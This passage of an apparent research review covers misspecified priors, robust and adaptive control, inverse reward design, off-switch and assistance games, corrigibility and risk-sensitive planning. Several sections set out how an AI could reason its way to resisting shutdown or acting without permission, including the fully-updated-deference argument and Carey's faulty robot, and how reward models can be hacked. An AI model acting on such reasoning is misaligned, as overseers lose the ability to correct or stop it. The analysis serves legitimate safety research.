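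The firm that overestimates price sensitivity finds evidence for whichever hypothesis it acts on. It eventually settles on one price for good, and which price depends on early chance events. If it settles on 4, it earns 44 per period instead of 54, and it will not discover the mistake from its later sales figures.

In a third case, one hypothesis fits better at both prices, and the firm becomes certain of it even if it recommends the worse price. Dai and colleagues also find that, under mild symmetry conditions, a posterior over many hypotheses is more likely to settle on one or a few of them than to keep moving among them all.

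### Bayesian learning that misses the best hypothesis

Even without this feedback, Bayesian learning can fail to converge to the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* where Bayesian learning never finds the best available hypothesis, no matter how much data it receives.

The task is to label each example 0 or 1. In one version of the problem, a single good classifier errs on 20 percent of examples, and each of infinitely many bad ones errs on 35 percent. The bad classifiers are always right on the 30 percent of examples that are easy, and they guess at random on the rest. Under the learner's hypotheses, a given classifier is equally likely to err on every example, which is false.

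After m examples, about 0.7m of them hard, each bad classifier has a probability of roughly 2^(−0.7m) of having classified every example correctly, so at least one of the first 2^(0.7m) or so probably has. Under the kind of prior that Grünwald and Langford consider, which declines slowly along the infinite list, that classifier's prior probability is also about 2^(−0.7m). The good classifier starts with a fixed prior probability, but it assigns the observed labels a probability of only about 2^(−0.72m). The bad classifier with no errors therefore has the higher posterior probability once m is large enough.

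The lucky classifier still errs on 35 percent of new examples. More data reveal this, but by then another bad classifier has made no errors on the data so far. In this construction, the learner's error rate can exceed the best classifier's by up to 16 percentage points. If the best classifier errs on 1 percent of examples, the learner can err on about 4 percent. Grünwald and Langford also prove that its long-run average error cannot exceed about 8 percent in that case. The data are enough to identify the good classifier, because a simple algorithm that minimises a statistical bound on the error rate finds it.

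Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression, where the learner fits a curve to data points. In their simplest experiment, half the points lay exactly at (0, 0). The others had x-values spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y-values that were pure noise around zero. The best prediction was always zero, and the simplest model in the prior made that prediction. But every model assumed the same amount of noise at all values of x. As the amount of data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex curves, which predicted badly. When the researchers made the noise uniform, standard Bayesian inference performed very well.

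Their repair gives the data less weight. It raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η:

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η by testing how well the posterior at each stage predicts the next observation. In one experiment it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. It did much better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and hardly worse when one of them was right. They note that researchers still need to find out how often the problem occurs in real data.

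With η = 0.4, the robot on the bridge would be less confident. After 199 safe crossings, it would estimate the risk at 0.31 percent, so it would still be using the safety line when the bridge collapsed. But it would stop using the line after 345 crossings, so if the bridge lasted for 400, the robot would be unprotected when it collapsed. Giving the data less weight delays the mistake but doesn't add the hypothesis that bridges wear out. It also weakens real warnings, so an observation that should multiply the odds of danger by ten thousand would multiply them by only about 40.

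### Optimal regulators with no safety margin

Control engineers learned decades ago that an optimal policy can be fragile. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator controls a linear system with Gaussian noise to minimise the average of a quadratic cost, one of the few problems for which engineers can compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. A Kalman filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and the regulator applies an input proportional to that estimate.

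Engineers measure a regulator's robustness partly by its gain margin, which is how far the strength of the system's response to inputs can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. Regulators that observe the whole state directly have a guaranteed gain margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of two. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that regulators that have to estimate the state have no guaranteed margin.

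Doyle proved this with a system described by two numbers. Let m be the true strength of the input relative to the model, so that m = 1 means the model is exact. The optimal regulator's gain is proportional to f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the weight on errors relative to effort. The filter's gain is proportional to d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the intensity of the disturbances. The system becomes unstable if

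(m − 1)·d·f > 1.

If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and an input just over 1 percent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. As q and σ grow, the tolerable error shrinks towards zero.

The regulator is optimal if m is exactly 1, and its model gives no probability to any other value. This is a counterexample to premise 3, because a moderate error, or even a tiny one, makes the optimal policy's losses grow without limit. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested deliberately making the filter less optimal by designing it for more noise than the model contains.

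### Adaptive controllers that drift

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, so it could in principle learn that an input is 1 percent stronger than expected. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several such algorithms stable, assuming that the designer knew the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. In their simulations, the controller's model contained one slow stage of response, but the real system also had a fast, well-damped stage that did not affect its steady behaviour. They gave the controller a constant target and added a small sine wave to the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a small,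 steady oscillation, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the whole system became unstable.

The drift comes from the learning rule, which changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the error times a measured signal. Both the error and the signal contain the sine wave, and the product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, so the parameter keeps moving in one direction. The algorithm changes the parameters in response to every error, even though doing so cannot remove the disturbance. Halving the disturbance makes the instability take about four times as long to develop, but does not prevent it.

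These algorithms are not Bayesian and do not plan ahead, so they show the danger of learning with an incomplete model but not how an optimal planner would perform. The engineers' remedies are still relevant to whether designers can do without rules. In the published version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) recommended adaptive control only where something else could guarantee stability, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable or another "safety net".

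In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring whether the input signals were informative enough to learn from. If they weren't, the controller could add small probing signals, as dual control recommends, or stop adapting. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, later noted that practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems had been an open problem since the early 1980s. It proposed a solution for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

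### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It used the class to predict where an object would go, and whenever the class changed, it stopped using the record of her earlier movements. As a result, by the time it predicted that she would keep walking into the car's path, it was too late to avoid her.

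The software had the same defect as a prior with a missing hypothesis, although it was not a Bayesian planner. None of its several explanations for the sensor data was a person crossing the road at that point. A designer who forgets jaywalkers when listing what people might do can also forget them when writing rules. A rule to brake for any object that might enter the lane would not have required anyone to think of jaywalkers, but it would also make a car brake for false alarms. Uber had built a one-second delay into its emergency response for that reason. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, so the remaining backup was a human operator, who was looking at a phone.

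## Uncertainty about what the designer wants

So far, the robot has usually known what each outcome was worth and been unsure only about where its actions would lead. Hubinger's question also covered uncertainty about the goal. One might hope that an agent unsure of its goal would avoid things its designer would hate, even if the designer never thought to forbid them.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a patch of terrain that its designer never mentioned. Crossing it saves 1 compared with going round. Apart from that saving, the designer would value a crossing at either +10 or −10, and the robot considers the two equally likely.

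| Plan | Terrain is worth +10 | Terrain is worth −10 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Ask for 0.1, then cross only if the terrain is good | 10.9 | −0.1 | 5.4 |

If the robot cannot ask, it crosses, just as it would if it knew that the terrain was worth exactly 0. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that, in general, maximising expected reward under a distribution over reward functions is the same as planning with the average reward function. Suppose that φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature, such as grass or dirt, a run ξ contains, and that w lists the value of each feature. The return is then wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of each amount times its value. Averaged over the robot's beliefs, the return becomes E[w]ᵀφ(ξ), so only the average values affect the choice.

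The equivalence assumes that the agent cannot learn more about the reward. If the delivery robot can ask, it can learn more, so it accepts a penalty of 0.1 for asking.

A designer can also make the robot go around the terrain by lowering the average return of crossing. If the bad case were −1000, crossing would have an expected return of −494. The robot would then avoid the terrain because of how bad it is on average, and would avoid it even if it were certain of that average. This doesn't refute premise 1, because crossing is the better bet at the original values and odds. A designer who thinks bad surprises are worse or more common than good ones has to put that belief in the prior.

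### Treating a reward function as evidence

Designers usually write a single reward function, the proxy reward, rather than a prior over rewards, and check that it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. A robot that takes it literally may drive through lava to save time.

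Their proposal, inverse reward design, treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

Here w* is the true list of values, w̃ is the list in the proxy, and M̃ is the training environment. The distribution π describes the runs that the designer expects from a robot that follows the proxy, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives

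P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w),

where φ̃ is the average amount of each feature in runs under the chosen proxy. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have chosen.

For example, suppose Alice can choose between a proxy that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across a lawn. The robot considers two possible true rewards equally likely. The dirt route earns 2 more than the lawn route under one, and 2 less under the other. With β = 1, a designer who prefers dirt chooses the dirt proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent, so a robot given that proxy becomes 88 percent sure that Alice prefers dirt. With β = 2, it becomes 98 percent sure.

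The robot learns nothing about lava because neither training route contains any. A designer who hates lava would choose each proxy with the same probability as one who loves it, so the posterior for lava's value is the same as the prior, whatever the proxy implies about it. The robot stays uncertain about exactly those features that the training environment could not test.

Computing Z(w) is hard because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other finds the behaviour that the chosen proxy produces in training and treats it as β expert demonstrations. A robot that trusts its designer more therefore acts as if it had seen more demonstrations.

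### Planning with the worst reward in the sample

A robot that maximised expected return would plan with the average of this posterior, and would still cross lava to save a step if lava's average value were close to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give it a pessimistic objective instead. The robot draws a sample of reward functions wᵢ from the posterior and chooses the run that does best under the worst of them:

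ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ).

The delivery robot would now go round the unknown terrain, because the worst return from going round is 0, compared with −9 for crossing. But this choice depends on what counts as zero. If we measure every return relative to crossing, crossing scores 0 under both rewards, while going round scores −11 if the terrain is good and +9 if it is bad. The worst-case planner then crosses, even though the designer's preferences haven't changed. Maximising expected return does not have this problem, because subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change their order.

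Somebody therefore has to choose a reference point as the robot's default. For example, if the starting state always scores zero, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. In preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average amount of each feature in the training runs, which makes a very uncertain robot try to do what it would have done in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

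They also found that taking the worst reward separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it once for the whole run. A separate minimum at each step lets one sampled reward function supply the bad value for lava and another the bad value for grass, whereas a single minimum needs one function that contains the worst case for every kind of terrain.

Their test domain, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot moves in four directions. Apart from the target, the training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. In the test maps, 5 percent of the squares were lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used inverse reward design with worst-case planning.

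In the two simplest versions, the robot could recognise the terrain directly. In one, it had an indicator for lava, but the training map gave the designer no reason to set its value correctly. In the other, two sensors agreed on every training square, but one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. The robot that used inverse reward design took into account that the proxy could equally well have relied on either sensor, so it went to the square that both identified as the target.

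Two harder versions had no lava indicator. Each square instead produced 50 noisy measurements whose distribution depended on its terrain. The intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fitted a linear reward to measurements from these three terrains or trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned the values to its output.

In the simple versions, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the robot that took its reward literally. It also avoided lava when the reward was a linear function of the raw measurements, even though neither the designer nor the robot had a concept of lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one as a target.

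Part of this success comes from the inference, which identifies what the proxy leaves open, but the caution comes from the worst-case objective that the researchers added. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this objective would also make the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. They expect asking the designer to be the better solution, but a robot that plans only for the worst case would not ask if asking reduced its reward. In the terrain example, asking could leave it with −0.1, while going round without asking guarantees 0.

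The prior over rewards must also contain a reward close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear combination of them would express what Alice wants, so the prior would not include the true reward. The method also assumes that designers make independent errors, but someone who forgets lava once may well forget it every time.

### An agent with an off switch

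Asking works because a person's answer depends on what they want, as does their decision to switch a machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to stop it. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but does not know U.

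A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the larger of the average of U and 0. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Its gain over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

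With the unknown terrain, U is 11 or −9, so waiting is worth 5.5 and crossing at once is worth 1, a gain of 4.5 from waiting. The robot doesn't need a rule about leaving its switch alone, because the human's decision gives it useful information. If the human pressed the switch at random, regardless of U, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 5.5 − 10e, so the robot should still wait as long as e is below 45 percent. But if the robot is 99 percent sure that the terrain is good, crossing at once is worth 10.8 and waiting is worth 10.89 − 10.98e. The robot then crosses without permission if the human errs more than about 0.8 percent of the time.

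Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure of the action's value and the human responds strongly to that value. The second is the expected loss if the human's corrections were random. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer; in the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

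Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In a simulated version where the robot also received a noisy estimate of U, it was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### Helping someone build a house

The off-switch game is a special case, with only one decision, of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. Earlier experiments with assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, based on the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan.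 Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

Early in training with PPO, a standard algorithm, most of the assistant's attempts to build were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of four PPO versions built 7 percent of the house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action, using a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and a tree search to choose what to do based on these predictions. With the same simulated person, it built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

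The assistant also needs a good model of people. Simulated builders that pursued the goal almost perfectly were poor predictors of real players. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. In a study with human players, the resulting assistant scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

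This answers the objection that planning under uncertainty about goals is feasible only in toy problems, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Laidlaw and colleagues measured helpfulness rather than obedience to a stop command, and mistakes could be undone by removing a misplaced block. They drew the test houses from the same collection as the training houses, and the assistant's predictions could represent any arrangement of blocks, so no possible goal was left out. The reward can also easily go wrong. In one variant, the researchers tried to reduce noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warned that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building.

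### When the model of the reward is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines how programmers' mistakes affect the incentive to defer. (CIRL is another name for assistance games.) In Carey's first example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The robot's code has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error, which would make the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

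The faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to use the robot at all. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot is uncertain about θ but carrying on looks best to it under every value it considers.

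Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards. A working robot follows the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it but then shuts down and earns 0. The expected value is 0.9. This benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the state in which the command works, because a faulty robot will avoid it.

Changing the reward for shutdown does not reliably fix the problem. If the reward is large, robots that work correctly also shut down and achieve nothing. If it equals the reward the robot would have expected from continuing, the robot lets itself be stopped when avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but not when avoiding it would slightly increase its reward. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module whose code they can verify and which still works if the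 prior or the reward model contains errors.

Carey says that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose the robot's prior allows only values of +5 and +10 for the unknown terrain. Crossing is then worth 8.5 on average. If the human wrongly objects one time in a hundred, waiting is worth about 8.4, so the robot crosses without permission. If the terrain is actually worth −10, the return is −9. Even if the human shouts a warning, the robot will conclude that the human is mistaken, because its prior rules out negative values.

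Even an agent whose prior includes the true reward can learn the wrong one if it misunderstands the person's choices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packets and high prices.

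They tested such errors on four simulated maps with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among the options available to her, and the robot inferred her reward from a different set of options that it believed she had. In each of five classes of error, the median loss was zero, because the robot's behaviour usually stayed the same. The averages differed greatly:

| Where the best route was | The robot's assumed options | Average loss | Largest loss |
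|---|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Partly overlap with the person's | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only in the robot's set | Include all the person's and more | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Only in the robot's set | Partly overlap with the person's | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The largest losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, she had only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot believed she had turned down shorter routes with even less lava, so it inferred that she wanted a long walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger set of assumed options, which makes the robot less likely to infer the opposite of what the person wants. If a person does something the robot thought impossible, its model has visibly failed, and they recommend that it return to a safe default policy, which is a hand-written rule.

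A prior over ordinary reward functions may also leave out what the designer wants because no ordinary reward function expresses it, and more observations of the designer cannot fix that. Skalse and Abate's proof implies that no such function exists when the designer has a budget in mind.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Computing an exact posterior over rewards is rarely feasible for large neural networks, so researchers often train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when networks that estimate future return disagree, or when simulated human raters do. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward in ways the designer did not intend. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6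 percent compared with nine other algorithms.

The method relies on Singha's explicit assumption that the proxy's expected error is limited by the amount of disagreement. Suppose an action is really worth 2. If three models rate it 9, 4 and 2, their disagreement is a warning. If all three rate it 9, there is no warning, although the average is further from the truth.

This matters for language models, which developers commonly train with reward models that predict which of two answers people will prefer. An ensemble of reward models can reveal errors caused by the random start of training or the order of the data. But its members usually learn from the same human comparisons and often start from the same pretrained network. Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every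 member learns to score the wrong answer higher, and adding more members makes the ensemble look more reliable without correcting the error.

### Deference after the agent has learned

Even without programming errors, deference based on uncertainty may be temporary. *The Off-Switch Game* concedes in its conclusion that if the robot has other sources of information about U, it may have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this into a general objection.

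Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. Pursuing the right goal is worth 1, and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. If the AI shuts down, it expects people to achieve 0.6 without it. Picking a goal at random has an expected value of only 0.33, and so does dividing its effort between the three, so shutting down is the best of these options. But if the AI can resist shutdown, watch people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue it, it may expect 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the delay. It would then have a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

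Making people harder to learn from does not solve the problem. The AI has a reason to defer only if people's choices reflect the right goal, and then it can learn that goal by watching them. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI plans with the average of the remaining goals, as the delivery robot did when it could not ask, and so behaves like an agent with one fixed goal.

This is harmful only if the AI learns the wrong goal. According to the essay, designers could let the AI learn and act on what it learned if they could write a prior that reliably led to the right goal, but nobody knows how to write such a prior, which is why designers want an off switch.

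*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the alternatives zero probability. He added that continuing to observe is an action, and that unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI should let people decide whether to allow it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself until then.

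Russell's second reply is sound for an AI that is unsure whether continuing is harmful, but weaker for a confident one, because even a small rate of human error can make asking look worse than acting, as it did for the robot that was 99 percent sure of the terrain.

Russell also argued that an AI that learned a goal 0.1 percent different from the true one would still give people at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit. This is true if the 0.1 percent measures the benefit lost, but a small error in the description of a goal can eliminate much more of the benefit. Alice's reward function was right about every terrain except lava, which made up only 5 percent of the test maps. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct, which is the problem of the missing hypothesis applied to rewards.

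Strong enough evidence can correct a Bayesian agent's confident beliefs, however much it has already learned, but only if the correct hypothesis had some prior probability. A sensible agent might invent new hypotheses after observing something it had given a one-in-a-billion chance. This would help, but Bayes' rule does not specify when to do so or which hypotheses to invent. Some accept that an agent should stop deferring once it has learned human values as well as anyone can. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the off switch as a protection against errors in the prior.

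*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, argues that an agent must keep recognizing that it may be flawed, whatever else it learns. The essay compares this to following moral rules. An agent that fully trusts its own judgement has no reason to follow a rule when it expects a better result from breaking it, so some of its doubts about its own reasoning must be permanent. A toy prior such as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can make a belief permanent, but according to the essay, building such a belief into a realistic general-purpose reasoner is much harder.

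### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not derive deference from uncertainty at all. The agent receives five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. It gets +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. It gets +1 if everything it tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
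4. It loses points for changing what it could still achieve on a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
5. It gets the ordinary reward for the task, which must lie between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that lower priorities cannot outweigh higher ones. Acting without approval loses 2α₁. In Nayebi's proof, the most that the agent could gain in return is 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from the fourth score and 2Bα₅ from the task. Waiting is therefore always best if

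2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

With B = 1, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy this condition, because 20 is more than 19. The method resembles the penalty of 2 for entering an uninspected shortcut, which also worked because the task reward could not exceed a known limit.

An agent like this waits even if it is certain what the human wants or thinks the human often makes mistakes, so it has no reason to stop deferring once it has learned everything it can. It also avoids a problem that Nayebi credits to Garber and colleagues, who found that in off-switch games where the human and the machine see different things, giving the human more information can make an uncertain machine less willing to wait.

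However, the agent asks for approval too often. When approval is available, it asks before crossing terrain that people have already let it cross many times, while a planner with the right beliefs would ask only when the answer was worth the delay. Obedience also does not ensure good results, since Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the formal conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average. The guarantee of benefit holds only if a vigilant human stops the agent whenever the available evidence suggests that shutting it off would be better.

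Nayebi extends the results to scores the agent learns from data, with a chance of failure that grows in proportion to the error in those scores. This error is the largest difference between the learned and intended totals over all possible histories, so a single situation missing from the training data, such as a bridge collapsing under a load, can make the error large.

The five scores depend on the agent's beliefs in different ways. An agent can usually tell whether it waited for approval, so the first score works like a rule about actions. The second and fourth compare what the agent expects before and after it acts, so they are only as reliable as its model of the world. A robot that is wrongly sure a bridge is safe will still ask for permission to cross, but asking protects it only if the person it asks knows the bridge is unsafe.

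## Planning for the worst plausible environment

A designer who doubts a prior can have the agent plan for the worst environments it still considers plausible, without having to find a better prior. Researchers call this pessimism. In Lavaland, a pessimistic robot avoided terrain that its designer had forgotten. The uncertainty in that case was about the reward, but the same method works for uncertainty about where actions lead.

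In a robust MDP, the designer specifies a set U of plausible environments instead of a distribution. The agent looks for the policy π with the best guaranteed expected return:

max over π of min over P in U of V_P(π).

We can picture this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the environment in U that is worst for it. Suppose the delivery robot's designer knows only that the probability p of a shaft lies between 0 and 0.01. The adversary chooses 0.01, so the robot inspects and is guaranteed an expected return of at least 0.79. If the designer allows every p from 0 to 1, the adversary chooses 1. Inspecting then lowers the return by 0.2 and brings no benefit, so the robot takes the long road on every delivery, even though it could find out at little loss whether the shortcut is clear.

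In longer problems, the game is easy to solve if the adversary can choose the probabilities separately for every state and action. The planner then uses the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum over the plausible probabilities at each step. This makes the agent very cautious, because it plans for the worst at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) points out that if the adversary can't choose separately, solving a robust MDP is NP-hard in general.

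Another difficulty, raised in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), is that research on robust MDPs usually assumes the agent already knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. To learn them, the agent would have to visit the states that a robust policy is supposed to avoid.

### An adversary with a budget

A designer can also start from the agent's own beliefs and limit how far the adversary may distort them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does this. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes, so it equals the expected return when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. It can also be written as

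CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The weights ξ multiply the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary gets the lowest average by giving the worst share α of outcomes the maximum weight, 1/α, and all others a weight of zero. The result is the average over that worst share, so maximising CVaR is the same as preparing for an adversary who can make any outcome up to 1/α times as probable as the agent believes.

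For the delivery robot, the only uncertainty is whether there is a shaft, so the adversary raises the prior probability p to p/α, or to 1 if p/α is larger. A robot that believes p is 0.0001 and maximises CVaR behaves like one that believes p is 0.0001/α and maximises expected return. It inspects if α is between 0.000125 and 0.5, and takes the long road if α is lower. If the true p is 0.01, any α in the range where the robot inspects corrects the designer's mistake, which would otherwise lose 9.8 per delivery. But if the robot believes p is exactly 0, p/α is also 0, and it drives in regardless of α.

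In most environments, bad luck can also lower the return. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) proves that a single limit on the adversary then covers both kinds of uncertainty. The adversary can make bad environments and bad luck within each environment more probable, as long as no complete history becomes more than 1/α times as probable. Suppose rotten boards cover the shaft and hold the robot half the time. With α = 0.01, the adversary can make a shaft 50 times as probable and the breaking of the boards twice as probable, or it can make a shaft 100 times as probable and leave the boards unchanged. Either way, a fall becomes 100 times as probable.

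Chow and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for a known MDP. Their adversary has a single budget to spread over the steps of a run. With α = 0.1, it can make any run at most ten times as probable. If it had a fresh budget of ten at every step, it could make some ten-step runs ten billion times as probable.

### Caution that changes during a run

Because CVaR is calculated over whole runs, how cautious an agent should be depends on what has already happened. Suppose α is 0.5 and a coin toss decides whether the agent loses 10 at the start. After a loss, it may accept a bet with even odds of winning 3 or losing 1. The worst half of all runs are those that began with the loss, and the bet raises their average from −10 to −9, so the agent accepts. If it recalculated CVaR for the bet alone after the loss, it would refuse, because the worse half of the bet is a loss of 1. An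 agent that is cautious about its total return can therefore take more risk after a bad start, which its designer may not expect.

For this reason, the usual Bellman equation fails for CVaR, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. Chow and colleagues add the current level of caution to the state. The level starts at α and, after each step, is multiplied by the factor that the adversary applied to the probability of what happened. In the example, the adversary doubles the probability of the initial loss, so the level rises from 0.5 to 1, after which the agent maximises its expected return.

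They believed this method finds the best policy for every α at once, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows it can choose the wrong policy, with no limit on how much the agent loses. In one example, it predicts a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a problem in which no policy of this form is optimal for all of α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because it would have to take three different actions in the same situation. The equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary still holds, but finding the best plan against that adversary is harder than it seemed. Rigter and colleagues extend the same construction to unknown environments, so their planner may share the flaw.

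### Dangers that reweighting cannot add

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent give the adversary a price instead of a budget. If the agent believes Q, the adversary may substitute any distribution P′, but pays λ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

min over P′ of [ E_P′(return) + λ·KL(P′‖Q) ] = −λ ln E_Q[ exp(−return/λ) ].

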